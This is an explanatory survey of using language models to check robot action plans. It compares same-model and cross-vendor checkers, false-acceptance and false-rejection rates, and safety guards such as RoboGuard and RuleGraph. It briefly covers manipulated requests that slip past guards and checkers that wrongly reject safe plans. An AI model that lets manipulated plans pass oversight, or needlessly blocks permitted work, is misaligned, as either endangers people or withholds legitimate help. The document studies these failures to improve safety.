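# Same-model and different-model language checkers for robot plans

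## What does it mean for a language model to check a robot's plan?

Many recent robots run on two AI models. The first is a large language model, usually one that takes in camera images as well as text, and it breaks a request into a sequence of steps. The second turns those steps into motor commands. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) describes this arrangement as common in humanoid robots. Google DeepMind (2026) built Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 for planning. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* presents its successor and a benchmark for how well such a model enforces safety constraints and judges what is physically feasible.

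The planner is the language model that writes the steps of the robot's plan. Plan checking adds another language-model call before the robot moves, in which a model called the checker reads the plan and accepts, rejects or criticises it. Papers also call the checker a verifier, judge, critic or evaluator. The same model can be both planner and checker. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) treats planning and evaluating as separate roles and uses GPT-4 for both in its running example.

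### One request, from instruction to movement

Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to take the frying pan off the stove and put the mug away in the cupboard. The robot's software describes the kitchen in text: the burner is on, a hot pan sits on it, the mug is on the table, the cupboard door is closed, and a dishcloth lies on the counter. The planner gets this description, the request and a list of the actions the robot can perform. It returns five steps:

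1. `Toggle_off(StoveBurner)`
2. `Pick_up(Pan)`
3. `Place(Pan, CounterTop)`, next to the dishcloth
4. `Pick_up(Mug)`
5. `Place(Mug, Cabinet)`

The example is invented, but the action names come from a household safety benchmark that Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues describe in *CAPSafe* (2026). Step 5 will fail because the cupboard is closed and no step opens it. Step 3 will work, but it is the worse mistake because it leaves a hot pan beside a cloth. *Cooking safety*, a public advice page from New Mexico DHSEM, names cooking as the leading cause of home fires and lists dish towels among the things to keep away from the stove. Turning off the burner in step 1 does not remove the hazard, because a real pan takes a while to cool, although in the CAPSafe simulator a burner drops to room temperature as soon as the robot switches it off.

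Whether a checker can catch either error depends first on what it receives. *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues, 2025) gives its checker only the goal and the list of actions. The checker comments on each line, tags steps to delete as REMOVE and absent steps as MISSING, and gives reasons. It could well notice that no step opens the cupboard, but it can't notice the cloth, which appears in neither the goal nor the actions. Farag and colleagues include the state of the room in their prompts, and *HomeGuard* (2026) supplies a photograph, so that the model can look for anything flammable around a stove before the robot switches it on.

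Checkers also differ in what they return. In *VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025), the checker examines each action in turn, along with a few actions on either side, and answers in a fixed format: keep the action, move it, remove it, or add a missing step before it. In the paper's example, a plan for making tea, the checker removes a second "pour tea" and adds the missing tea bag.

The planner then uses the criticism to rewrite the plan, and the checker reads the new version. In a good revision of the kitchen plan, the robot would hang up the cloth before lifting the pan, open the cupboard before fetching the mug, and close the door afterwards. Hariharan and colleagues allow five such rounds. In their tests, the checker had no further objections to 62% of action sequences after the first round and 96.5% by the third, though those sequences may still have contained errors. The sequences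 were recordings of people doing household tasks in a simulator, not plans written by a language model.

When the rounds run out, Hariharan and colleagues return the last version even if objections remain. *Verify2Act* (2026), whose critic uses a learned simulation of the scene as well as language, allows two new plans and then has the robot execute the latest one, verified or not. Such a check can improve a plan but can't block a bad one. Some systems check the work even later. In *Adaptive Domain Modeling with Language Models* (2025), a validator reviews the log and the final state after the robot has finished, which would be too late in the dishcloth example.

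### Three different things to check

"Is this plan all right?" bundles together three tasks, and a checker can be good at one and poor at another.

A language model can check whether the robot is able to carry out the plan at all. *Embodied Agent Interface* (2024) sorts failures of this kind into missing steps, such as not opening a closed cupboard before reaching into it, steps in the wrong order, and affordance errors, where the object does not permit the action, such as opening something that has no door.

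A checker can also test whether the plan reaches the goal. A plan that puts away the mug but ignores the pan might run without errors and still leave the request half done. Fixing the first kind of error does not necessarily fix this one. The system in *SAGE* (2026) uses a symbolic verifier, which is an ordinary program rather than a language model. It tests each action against written rules about what must be true before the action. On 305 simulated household tasks, turning on the verifier made more plans valid but did not raise the share that achieved their goals.

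A plan must also be safe. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must put down a knife while a child is nearby. The robot can achieve the goal by laying the knife on the table or shutting it in a drawer, but only the drawer is safe. The paper sorts plans into infeasible, feasible but unsafe, and safe, where "feasible" means that the robot can execute the plan and that the plan achieves the goal. The best of the 23 planners tested failed to produce a feasible plan on 0.4% of tasks and produced a dangerous one on about 28%. If that pattern holds for other strong planners, most of the remaining problems for a checker to find are hazards rather than obstacles such as closed cupboards.

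A plan can also leave hazards behind after it ends. *A Framework for Benchmarking and Aligning Task-Planning Safety in LLM-Based Embodied Agents* (2025) requires each action to be safe and the room to be safe when the robot stops. Scenes in CAPSafe have an average of 12 potential hazards. About five arise during the task and seven afterwards, such as a burner left on or a cupboard left open.

A symbolic verifier can determine whether a robot can execute a plan and whether the plan reaches its goal, if somebody has written down the rules. Rules about hot pans and cloth are harder to write in full, because another kitchen may have a candle or a paper bag instead. Grigorev and colleagues argue for using a language model because planning systems built on formal rules struggle with tasks that need common sense.

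Even a perfect plan check covers only the plan, not how the robot carries it out. When Verify2Act and the systems it was compared with ran on a small real arm stacking blocks, at least 93% of the executed plans were correct, yet between 17% and 47% of the attempts failed because of how the arm carried out the plan.

### False acceptance and false rejection

A checker errs when it passes a plan that is wrong or unsafe (a false acceptance) or blocks one that is correct and safe (a false rejection).

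The literature has no settled names for these mistakes. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, use "false positive" for accepting a wrong answer, and *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026) uses it for a robot going ahead with a task it should have refused. Hariharan and colleagues count an error flagged by the checker as the "positive", so their false positive is the opposite mistake, a good step wrongly struck out.

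Farag and colleagues gave each model 500 safe and 500 unsafe actions, each with a description of the room, and asked it to judge whether each action was safe. These were single actions rather than whole plans, but the results are counted the same way. The counts below are calculated from the rates they report.

| Checker | Unsafe actions passed (false acceptance) | Unsafe actions blocked | Safe actions passed | Safe actions blocked (false rejection) | Correct verdicts |
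|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 108 | 392 | 448 | 52 | 84.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 13 | 487 | 420 | 80 | 90.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 41 | 459 | 467 | 33 | 92.6% |

Qwen3-32B gives the most correct verdicts of the nine models in the study, but it also passes three times as many unsafe actions as GPT-5-mini. Choosing a checker by accuracy alone would therefore not select the model that catches the most unsafe actions.

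The even split between safe and unsafe also makes the checkers look better than they would in a working kitchen, where most plans are presumably safe. If 50 actions in 1,000 were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, GPT-4.1 would pass about 11 unsafe actions and block about 99 safe ones. GPT-5-mini would pass one or perhaps two unsafe actions and block 152 safe ones, so most of the alarms from either model would be false.

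For a robot, it is often worth accepting more false rejections to avoid false acceptances. A false rejection usually means another round of planning, whereas a false acceptance leads to physical action, which can't always be undone. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) bases its safety method on this difference. If a robot tries a reversible action on a false belief, it loses a bounded amount of time and learns that the belief was wrong. Before an irreversible action, it must confirm by measurement that the required conditions hold. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) similarly concludes that because physical harm is permanent, defences need to act before it happens. In the kitchen plan, a checker that misses the closed cupboard probably causes only a failed attempt, but one that misses the cloth may let the robot destroy the kitchen.

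But false rejections also cause problems. A checker that blocks every plan makes the robot useless, and doing nothing is not always safe. If the checker rejects the whole kitchen plan, it also holds up step 1, and the burner stays on.

There is some evidence that models checking their own work tend towards the more serious mistake, which is approving a wrong answer. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models judged their own answers to questions about medical images, and the odds of a wrong verdict were 56 times higher when the answer was incorrect. Reading medical images is very different from planning a robot's actions, so this result is a reason to test for the same tendency in robot planning, not proof of it.

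### How different the checker is from the planner

A builder who wants a checker can choose how far to move away from the planner's own model.

| Who checks | What changes | What planner and checker may still share |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, in the same conversation | Only the prompt | Everything, including the text that led to the plan |
| The same model, in a fresh conversation | The conversation history | All of the model's weights and training |
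| Another size or version from the same family | The weights | Much of the training data and method |
| A model from another family | The weights and often the training method | Some training data, and sometimes the vendor |
| A model from another vendor | The company as well | Public text that both companies trained on |

The first two rows are same-model checkers, the third is a same-family checker, and the last two are different-family checkers. A different family nearly always means a different vendor, but Lu and colleagues count Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as two families. They also count the raw and further-trained versions of a single model as separate families, so some of their "cross-family" pairs would belong in the third row.

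Small choices can also move a checker along the scale. When Farag and colleagues ask a model to reflect on its plan, they call it "the plan you generated before" in the prompt. If a fresh conversation left that phrase out, the model would not be told whose plan it was reading.

Models far apart on this scale can still make the same errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) describes a similar scale for reviewing code and documents, from the same session to a fresh session to a different model, and warns that using a model from a different developer does not guarantee different training data or unrelated errors. Samani and Atkeson add that shared context can also make models err alike. In the kitchen example, if the robot's camera misses the dishcloth, the text description leaves it out, and every checker that works from that description will pass step 3, regardless of who built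 the checker.

A shared error is a mistake that the planner makes and the checker fails to catch. (The term also covers a mistake that two checkers both miss.) Its frequency is a simple product:

share of plans that are wrong and pass = share of plans that are wrong × share of those wrong plans that the checker accepts

Suppose the planner gets 10 plans in 100 wrong. A checker that accepts about a fifth of bad plans, regardless of which planner wrote them, would let about two through. But suppose the planner put the pan beside the cloth because its training taught it too little about how long pans stay hot. A checker with the same gap would have no basis for rejecting the plan, and if most of the ten mistakes are of this sort, eight or nine could pass. The relevant false-acceptance rate is therefore the checker's rate on this planner's mistakes, which Samani and Atkeson also recommend measuring.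 The CAPSafe counts don't provide that rate, because their unsafe actions came from a rule-based generator rather than a planner. Researchers have to measure how much the errors of different vendors' models overlap.

A fair comparison must also account for the checker's strength and strictness. A checker from another vendor might catch more errors only because it is a stronger model, a confound that Song acknowledges in his own experiment. Or it might reject more plans of every kind, which would reduce shared errors but increase false rejections, and a stricter prompt might have had the same effect on the same-model checker. The question is whether moving along the scale, from the planner's own conversation to another vendor's model, reduces shared errors in robot plans by more than extra strength or strictness would.

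## Which models check plans in existing robot systems?

Most published robot systems that name their models use the same model, with the same weights, as both planner and checker. A paper can still fairly call the checker separate or independent, because it gets its own prompt and often its own selection of information.

### Planners that check themselves

*ISR-LLM* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system of this kind. A language model first translates the request into the Planning Domain Definition Language, a formal notation for objects, states and actions. A planner then writes a plan, a validator checks it, and the planner revises it. Zhou and colleagues tried two validators, the language model itself and an external one, on cooking, block-stacking and ball-moving tasks. They reported markedly higher success rates than other language-model planners.

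*Self-Corrective Task Planning by Inverse Prompting with Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison on later models. Each method received 120 cases from the same three kinds of task, and a rule-based simulator tested the plans. GPT-4o-mini's plans succeeded 54% of the time with no check, 61% when the model checked them itself and 70% when a symbolic verifier checked them. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, the rates were 59%, 69% and 89%. (The paper prints 72% for Gemini's self-check, but its six results average 69%.) For both models, self-checking raised the success rate less than half as much as the symbolic verifier did.

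Lee and colleagues' method, InversePrompt, keeps the single model but changes how it checks. The model works out the state an action should produce, generates and applies the reverse action, and compares the result with the starting state. In one case, the plan told a robot in room 1 to pick up a ball in room 2. The ordinary self-check rejected the step for a false reason, that the ball was not in room 2. Inverse prompting found the real fault, because undoing the pick-up left the robot in room 2 although it had started in room 1.

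Changing the prompt but not the model raised success by 17 to 20 percentage points, to 78% for GPT-4o-mini and 89% for Gemini. Both results matched or beat the symbolic verifier. Anyone who switches to another vendor's checker and rewrites the prompt at the same time could easily credit the new checker with a gain that came from the prompt.

GPT-4o-mini with inverse prompting judged only 67% of plans correctly, and only 35% in the easier block-stacking task, even though 90% of the plans there succeeded. If both block-stacking figures describe the same 20 final plans, at least 11 of the 13 wrong verdicts were false rejections. On a real robot arm, the ordinary self-check wrongly approved picking up granola while the gripper still held a mushroom, and the arm hit the mushroom.

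Lee and colleagues did not have GPT-4o-mini check Gemini's plans or Gemini check GPT-4o-mini's. They argue for self-correction partly because outside resources, including additional language models, may cost too much.

### A second call with different information

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a system that keeps the two calls more separate. It guards a GPT-4o planner with another instance of GPT-4o. The second instance receives three general safety rules (respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, avoid hazardous areas), a description of what the robot can do, and the robot's current map, but not the user's request or the plan.

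GPT-4o uses these to write rules for the particular place, expressed in linear temporal logic, a formal notation for conditions such as "always" and "eventually". An ordinary program then steps through the plan, tests it against the rules, and substitutes behaviour that complies if the plan breaks one. GPT-4o therefore never judges the plan, and the checker is a language model followed by a symbolic verifier.

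Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the program will always enforce the rules it receives, so safety depends on whether GPT-4o wrote the right ones. Some failures came from subtle meanings, as when GPT-4o had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. In a simulated office building, 4.3% of deliberately manipulated requests led to harmful behaviour when GPT-4o was prompted to reason step by step before writing the rules, compared with 12.8% when it was prompted to write them directly. The guard did not stop the robot from completing any of the harmless test tasks.

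Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2025), in *SafePlan*, use four stages:

1. A language model screens the request against the law and social values, then the organisation's policies, then the risks to the people involved.
2. It lists the conditions that must hold before, during and after the task.
3. A "second LLM" writes the robot's code, with that list as a guide.
4. A language model checks the code against the list, up to three times, and the system blocks the code if every check finds a fault.

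The results list one model per run, either GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Gemini 1.5 Pro. The paper reports no run that pairs two different models, although its term "second LLM" suggests one.

Obi and colleagues tested the first stage on 621 requests, 494 of them unsafe. With an ordinary prompt, the three models accepted every safe request and 61% to 86% of the unsafe ones. With SafePlan's prompt, they accepted only 6% to 8% of the unsafe requests but also rejected 29% to 43% of the safe ones.

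SafePlan tested its later stages on 18 simulated tasks chosen because earlier systems got them wrong. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 22% without checks to 95% with SafePlan, but this measure counts blocking faulty code as a success. In the six tasks that tested whether the code used only objects present in the scene, GPT-4o with SafePlan ran no code and scored 100%. Blocking faulty code is a checker's job, but the success rate doesn't measure how often the robot completes its task.

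### One model in every role

Taheri, Taban and colleagues (October 2026) compared RoboGuard and SafePlan with their own system, RuleGraph, in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*. RuleGraph is designed to refuse the harmful part of a request and carry out the rest.

RuleGraph turns six general principles into rules about the objects in the robot's surroundings. It splits the request into sub-tasks, marks each as legitimate or not, and writes a safe goal from the legitimate ones. Then it writes a separate plan for each relevant rule. A simulator tests whether the robot could physically carry out each plan, a language-model judge checks whether the plan obeys its rule, and the planner revises it up to seven times. The system then combines the plans in pairs, checking each new plan against both sets of rules, until one plan satisfies all the rules.

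In one of the paper's examples, somebody asks the robot to tidy a living room, turn on the television and balance an open bottle on top of it. RuleGraph removes the bottle from the goal and writes a plan for each of the three remaining rules. It merges the first two plans, then merges the result with the third.

Taheri and colleagues ran every component of every system on GPT-4o, already an old model, to make the comparison fair. They then repeated the smaller benchmark with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite in every role. In the table, "harmful" is the share of requests whose final plan still caused the harm. "Correct" is the share the system handled properly, either by refusing a wholly harmful request or by completing only the legitimate part of a mixed one.

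| System | 70 harmful requests, GPT-4o | 97 mostly mixed requests, GPT-4o | 70 harmful requests, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-plan judge | 4.3% harmful, 87.1% correct | 14.4% harmful, 18.6% correct | 2.9% harmful, 85.7% correct |
| RoboGuard | 5.7% harmful, 82.9% correct | 9.3% harmful, 16.5% correct | 10.0% harmful, 72.9% correct |
| SafePlan | 2.9% harmful, 94.3% correct | 5.2% harmful, 19.6% correct | 7.1% harmful, 91.4% correct |
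| RuleGraph | 0% harmful, 98.6% correct | 0% harmful, 83.5% correct | 0% harmful, 100% correct |

The single-plan judge is the simplest same-model checker here. GPT-4o writes one plan, GPT-4o judges it, and the planner revises it. Without the judge, GPT-4o produced harmful plans for 69 of the 70 harmful requests and for all 97 requests in the other set. With the judge, those counts fell to 3 and 14. A model can evidently reject a plan it would have written itself. But the test requests were designed to mislead the planner, and a judge asked directly about safety may be harder to mislead. The result may not extend to mistakes caused by gaps in the model's knowledge.

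Switching from GPT-4o to Gemini changed the number of harmful plans by at most three for any system, which is too small a difference to rank the two models. The rerun also replaced both the planner and the checker, so it can't show how Gemini would judge GPT-4o's plans.

The arrangement of the calls made a much bigger difference. With all systems running on GPT-4o, the single-plan judge handled 19% of the mostly mixed requests correctly, and RuleGraph handled 84%. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, which rewards partial completion, because only RuleGraph was designed to complete requests partially. When Taheri and colleagues kept the other stages but made one planner handle all the rules at once, the figure was 67%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from sorting the sub-tasks and setting a safe goal rather than from the separate plans.

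### How a wrong specification gets through

Taheri and colleagues traced every harmful plan that passed RoboGuard to a mistake in the rules GPT-4o had written. One request was to put an oven mitt on the counter, which is fine, and to leave the oven running with its door open, which is a fire hazard. GPT-4o wrote a rule that the robot must never switch the oven *off*. The program enforced this rule and accepted the whole plan.

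Another request involved removing a carbon monoxide detector from its outlet. GPT-4o's rules for RoboGuard prohibited switching the detector off but not removing it. They also required the detector to end up on a closet shelf, so a plan could pass the check only if it produced the harmful outcome.

SafePlan has more stages, but it failed on the same request. Its screening stage classified the request as a routine audit, the next stage set the relocation as the goal, and the last stage confirmed that the plan achieved that goal. No stage tested whether the specification was safe; the later checks tested only whether the plan matched it.

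Even if another vendor's model had carried out SafePlan's final check perfectly, it would still have approved the plan, because the plan matched the specification. A checker from a different model family can catch a mistake in the specification only if it sees the original request and the scene, and is asked to question the specification.

### What "independent" means in these papers

RuleGraph's judge also runs on the planner's model, but it never sees the planner's explanation of how the plan avoids each harm. Taheri and colleagues withhold the explanation because a persuasive argument could lead the judge to approve an unsafe plan. In the kitchen example, a planner might write that it turned the burner off first, so the pan is safe to put down anywhere. The judge might accept this if it read it, but without the explanation it has to work out from the steps and the room whether the pan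 is safe. The idea is sensible, but Taheri and colleagues did not test the judge with and without the explanation, so its effect is unknown.

*PerceptTwin* (Gauthier, Morin and Paull, 2026) separates the planner and the judge in another way. It builds a simulation of the room from the robot's own map and runs the plan there. The judge receives the user's request and a list of what changed in the simulated room, but is "otherwise isolated" from the planner. It labels the plan unsafe, incorrect or correct, and gives a reason. With feedback from the simulation and the judge, plan success improved by about 39% on average across three planners, GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. That figure measures the whole system, so the judge's own contribution is hard to determine.

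These arrangements all limit the information that reaches the checker. They can shield it from a misleading argument by the planner or a user, but can't give it knowledge that its model lacks. The table lists the planner and checker models for the systems whose papers name both. It also includes VerifyLLM, the checker that Grigorev and colleagues built.

| System | Planner | Checker | What separates them |
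|---|---|---|---|
| InversePrompt | GPT-4o-mini or Gemini 1.5 Flash | The same model | A different prompt |
| RoboGuard | GPT-4o | GPT-4o writes rules and a program applies them | The second GPT-4o sees neither request nor plan |
| SafePlan | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Gemini 1.5 Pro | The same model, as far as the results show | Separate stages |
| RuleGraph | GPT-4o or Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | The same model | The judge doesn't see the planner's explanation |
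| VerifyLLM | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 1B or Claude | A separate module and, with Claude, another vendor |

### Systems that mix models

VerifyLLM is the only system in the table whose planner and checker come from different vendors. It translates the task into linear temporal logic, then reviews the actions repeatedly until the plan stops changing. Grigorev and colleagues tested it on 71 household instructions and compared the resulting plans with reference plans. The first row below gives the scores for unchecked plans written by Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model from Meta. The error counts are averages per plan.

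| Check | Similarity to reference (1 = identical) | Missing actions | Extra actions | Ordering errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 10.3 | 9.1 | 16.5 |
| VerifyLLM on Llama 3.2 1B | 0.10 | 11.2 | 9.1 | 15.1 |
| VerifyLLM on Claude | 0.18 | 10.2 | 8.3 | 9.5 |

Claude did far better than the planner's own model, which increased the number of missing actions. But Claude is also a much larger model, and Grigorev and colleagues attribute the improvement to size rather than vendor. The scores also don't isolate error-finding, because VerifyLLM edits the plan as it checks it, so a model that writes better plans scores higher even if it notices no more mistakes. A good plan also scores lower if it differs from the reference. The plans checked by Claude still lacked about ten actions each, so the study compares two ways of repairing very poor plans.

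Other designs don't require a particular pairing of planner and checker. Hariharan and colleagues keep the judge separate so that a builder can swap in another model, and they tested combinations of several planners and judges on household tasks. *RoboSafe* (2025) uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to guard three kinds of robot agent, including one that writes its plans as code and one that reflects on its past failures. The paper recommends Gemini as "a cutting-edge vision-language model", which is a reason to choose a capable guard regardless of who made the planner.

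*PlanGuard* (2026) comes closer to an argument for diversity. It gathered plans from six planners and had three judges label each plan for safety, with the aim that their consensus would reduce the bias of any single judge. The paper also groups the planners into three "model families", which are types of model: general vision-language models, models with extra training for physical tasks, and models that produce robot actions directly. "Cross-family" in that paper therefore doesn't mean "cross-vendor". The three judges produced their labels in advance, so they didn't have to run every time a robot made a plan.

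### Why one model is common

The reason researchers give most plainly for using one model throughout is fair comparison. If RuleGraph had used a stronger model than RoboGuard, nobody could tell whether better results came from its design or its model. *Verify2Act* gives all the methods it compares the same GPT-4o, prompts and motor skills, so that differences reflect the method of checking. Using one model throughout is the simplest way to keep a comparison fair, but the planner and checker don't have to match. Every system in a comparison could use GPT-4o to plan and Gemini to check.

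Cost and delay matter more once a robot is working. RoboGuard needs one model call and about 4,330 tokens (the word fragments that vendors charge for) per check, which Ravichandran and colleagues consider light enough to run while the robot operates. RuleGraph needs many more calls. With eight relevant rules and no duplicate plans, it would write eight plans, then four, two and one as it merged them. If every plan passed on the first attempt, that would take 15 rounds of planning and judging, or 30 calls. If every plan needed all seven attempts, it would take 210 calls.

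A robot that already makes a separate call to check its plan could send that call to another vendor for about the same price, if the two models are similarly priced. The main added burdens are a second account, a second service that may be down when the robot needs it and, for a robot that runs its models on board, memory for another set of weights. Prompts may also need adjusting, though perhaps not by much. When Taheri and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Gemini and left the other settings unchanged, RuleGraph handled all 70 requests correctly.

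## How well does a language model find errors in its own plans?

Most experiments on self-checking use puzzles instead of robots, because a program can determine whether a plan for a puzzle is correct. The usual puzzle is Blocksworld, in which a hand rearranges stacks of blocks on a table, holding one block at a time.

### The blocks test

Researchers write the rules of Blocksworld in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the notation that ISR-LLM uses for robot tasks. The hand can pick a block up from the table, put it down on the table, stack it on another block, or unstack it. Each of these four actions has preconditions, which must be true beforehand, and effects, which are true afterwards. To pick up a block, for example, the hand must be empty, and the block must be on the table with nothing on top of it. A problem adds a list of starting facts and a goal, such as "block 3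 is on block 2".

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) gives the standard definition, under which a plan is valid only if the hand can perform every action when it comes up and the final state meets the goal. A program called VAL tests both conditions by working through the plan one action at a time and updating the list of facts as it goes. If an action is impossible, VAL reports the first such action and the preconditions that failed. VAL is a symbolic verifier whose verdict is always correct within the written rules, so researchers can use it to count exactly how many invalid plans a language model accepts.

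### GPT-4 as its own checker

In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) used GPT-4 as both planner and checker on 100 Blocksworld problems. The checking prompt contained the rules in English, the problem and the plan. If GPT-4 rejected a plan, it received its own criticism and wrote a new plan, for up to 15 rounds.

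GPT-4's first plans solved 40 of the 100 problems. The number rose to 55 when GPT-4 checked its own plans, and to 88 when VAL checked them. Valmeekam and colleagues point out that even the rise from 40 to 55 may be partly due to the extra attempts.

GPT-4 approved 92 of the 100 final plans, but about four in ten of those (38) were invalid. It rejected the other eight, one of which was valid.

GPT-4 approved 38 of the 45 invalid final plans, which the paper gives as a false-acceptance rate of 84%. That count leaves out most of GPT-4's correct rejections, because the planner replaced each plan that GPT-4 correctly rejected. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) gives a better idea of how GPT-4 did on a single plan. Of 500 block plans, GPT-4 accepted 64 of the 345 invalid ones (19%) and rejected 24 of the 155 valid ones (15%).

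A rate of 19% per plan is still high for a system that keeps retrying. If the planner wrote only invalid plans, and each had an independent 19% chance of approval, the checker would approve at least one within five rounds about 64% of the time, and within 15 rounds about 95% of the time. Real rounds are not independent, and a planner sometimes writes a valid plan, but the calculation shows how a middling checker can end up approving so many bad final plans.

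### Judging, explaining and using the explanation

Stechly and colleagues used two kinds of problem besides planning. In the Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, it must colour the points of a network so that no two linked points have the same colour. For planning, they used ordinary Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same rules but replaces the words with unrelated ones, so "put down" becomes "succumb".

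The study separated three jobs that a self-checking loop combines: deciding whether an answer is right, explaining what is wrong with it, and using the explanation to write a better answer. The table shows the percentage of 100 problems that GPT-4 solved. In the last three columns, a program checked the answers.

| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | Program says only "wrong" | Program names the first error | Up to 15 fresh guesses, no criticism |
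|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

Self-checking made the results worse in three of the four tasks. In two of them GPT-4 was too strict, the opposite of the problem in 2023. It rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and 100 of 103 correct plans in the disguised Blocksworld, so the loop discarded correct answers and often finished on worse ones. A model can be too lenient with one kind of problem and far too strict with another, so the tendency to approve wrong answers that *Verification Mirage* found with medical images does not hold for every task.

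GPT-4's explanations were unreliable too. It cited edges that did not exist when criticising graph colourings, and it often misjudged whether an action's preconditions held. In one test of the Game of 24, every expression it received equalled 24. GPT-4 calculated 24 for 81.6% of them but labelled only 79.1% as correct, so it sometimes calculated the right value and still gave the wrong verdict.

The last column tests whether criticism matters. GPT-4 answered the same question repeatedly, without seeing its earlier attempts, until the program accepted an answer or the guesses ran out. This gave most of the benefit of the more elaborate loops. With 25 guesses instead of 15, this method did better than every kind of feedback in three of the tasks. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from having enough guesses and a reliable verifier.

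Ordinary Blocksworld fits that conclusion less well. Naming the first error in GPT-4's plan raised success from 60% to 87%, while 25 fresh guesses reached only 72%. An accurate explanation seems to have helped considerably on the one task that GPT-4 already handled fairly well.

Repeated guessing also needs a way to recognise the right answer. When Stechly and colleagues replaced the checking program with a vote, taking the most common of 15 answers, GPT-4 solved 42% of the Blocksworld problems, hardly more than with a single attempt.

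Results vary even more outside planning. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tabulates results from several papers. On school arithmetic problems, GPT-4's score fell from 95.5% to 89% when it corrected itself, but rose to 97.5% with external help. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's score fell from 75.8% to 41.8% when it corrected itself and rose to 89.7% with help. In code repair, GPT-4 succeeded 33.3% of the time with its own feedback and 52.6% with a person's. Blocksworld is the only entry in the table where self-correction raised a starting score.

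The external help in that table includes sound verifiers, human comments and rules that stop the loop once the answer is known to be correct. Such a rule helps a lot in a multiple-choice test because, as Stechly and colleagues observe, a model that is told "wrong" often enough can find the right option by elimination. A robot builder has no answer key, so can't use this kind of rule. Every model in the table is GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so the results show how well older models corrected themselves.

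### When self-checking worked

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, got much better results from models available in October 2024. They gave the model 16 solved examples before it wrote a plan, then had the same model check the plan. For each action, the instructions required the model to look up the preconditions, verify that they held, apply the action and write out the resulting state. It could not skip steps, and it had to conclude that the plan was correct, that it was wrong, or that it did not reach the goal.

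If the model rejected its plan, it tried again with its failed plans and criticisms in the prompt, for up to ten rounds. VAL scored the final plan but gave the model no help along the way. In a separate comparison, VAL took over the checking. These are the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro, as percentages of problems solved:

| Task | No check | Gemini checks itself | VAL checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8 | 85.5 | 91.5 |
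| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2 | 79.5 | 92.7 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3 | 35.2 | 37.3 |
| Parcel delivery | 60.7 | 93.2 | 95.0 |
| Parcel delivery, hard | 18.9 | 32.8 | 38.8 |
| Robot in rooms with keys | 57.7 | 75.2 | 79.8 |
| Robot in rooms with keys, hard | 39.7 | 43.5 | 52.3 |

On several tasks, self-checking produced most of the improvement that checking with VAL did. Other large models also improved with self-checking. On the smaller Blocksworld problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 68% to 89.5% and GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2%. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open model from Google, improved slightly on delivery problems but not on Blocksworld.

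In one recorded run, the model's first plan included picking up a block that had another on top of it, and the check found the error at step nine. The second plan had a similar error at the same step. The third reached the goal after six steps but then included picking up a block "from the table" that was sitting on another block, which the check also caught. The fourth plan was valid, although it ended by lifting a block and putting it back. Even in the check of this plan, the written state at one point listed the same block as both clear and not clear.

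The remaining mistakes were mostly false acceptances, and false rejections were very rare. In a test on 1,000 problems with three to seven blocks, a majority vote over five separate checks raised the final score from 79.7% to 84.6% but took more than twice as many model calls.

### What made the difference

One of Bohnet and colleagues' experiments is evidence against the obvious explanation, which is that the models are newer. They ran Gemini 1.5 Pro with the older style of prompt, using planning prompts from Valmeekam's group and Stechly's checking templates. With the problems in ordinary English, self-checking barely changed the model's score, from 18.5% to 19.2%. When they stated the problems in PDDL and prompted the same model to reason step by step, self-checking raised its score from 39.2% to 65%.

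They also removed parts of the checking prompt step by step. Each row below shows the results after a further removal, and all the scores are for Blocksworld with three to seven blocks.

| Checking prompt | First plan valid | Final plan valid |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, without examples | 55.7% | 79.5% |
| Without the domain's rules | 56.0% | 74.4% |
| Also without the three instructions for each action | 55.2% | 64.0% |
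| Also without "verify each action" | 56.1% | 57.5% |

The last prompt still asked the model to evaluate the plan carefully and reason through it, but it was almost useless. Most of the gain came from making the model track the state after each action. This is close to what VAL does, except that the model works in text and sometimes makes mistakes.

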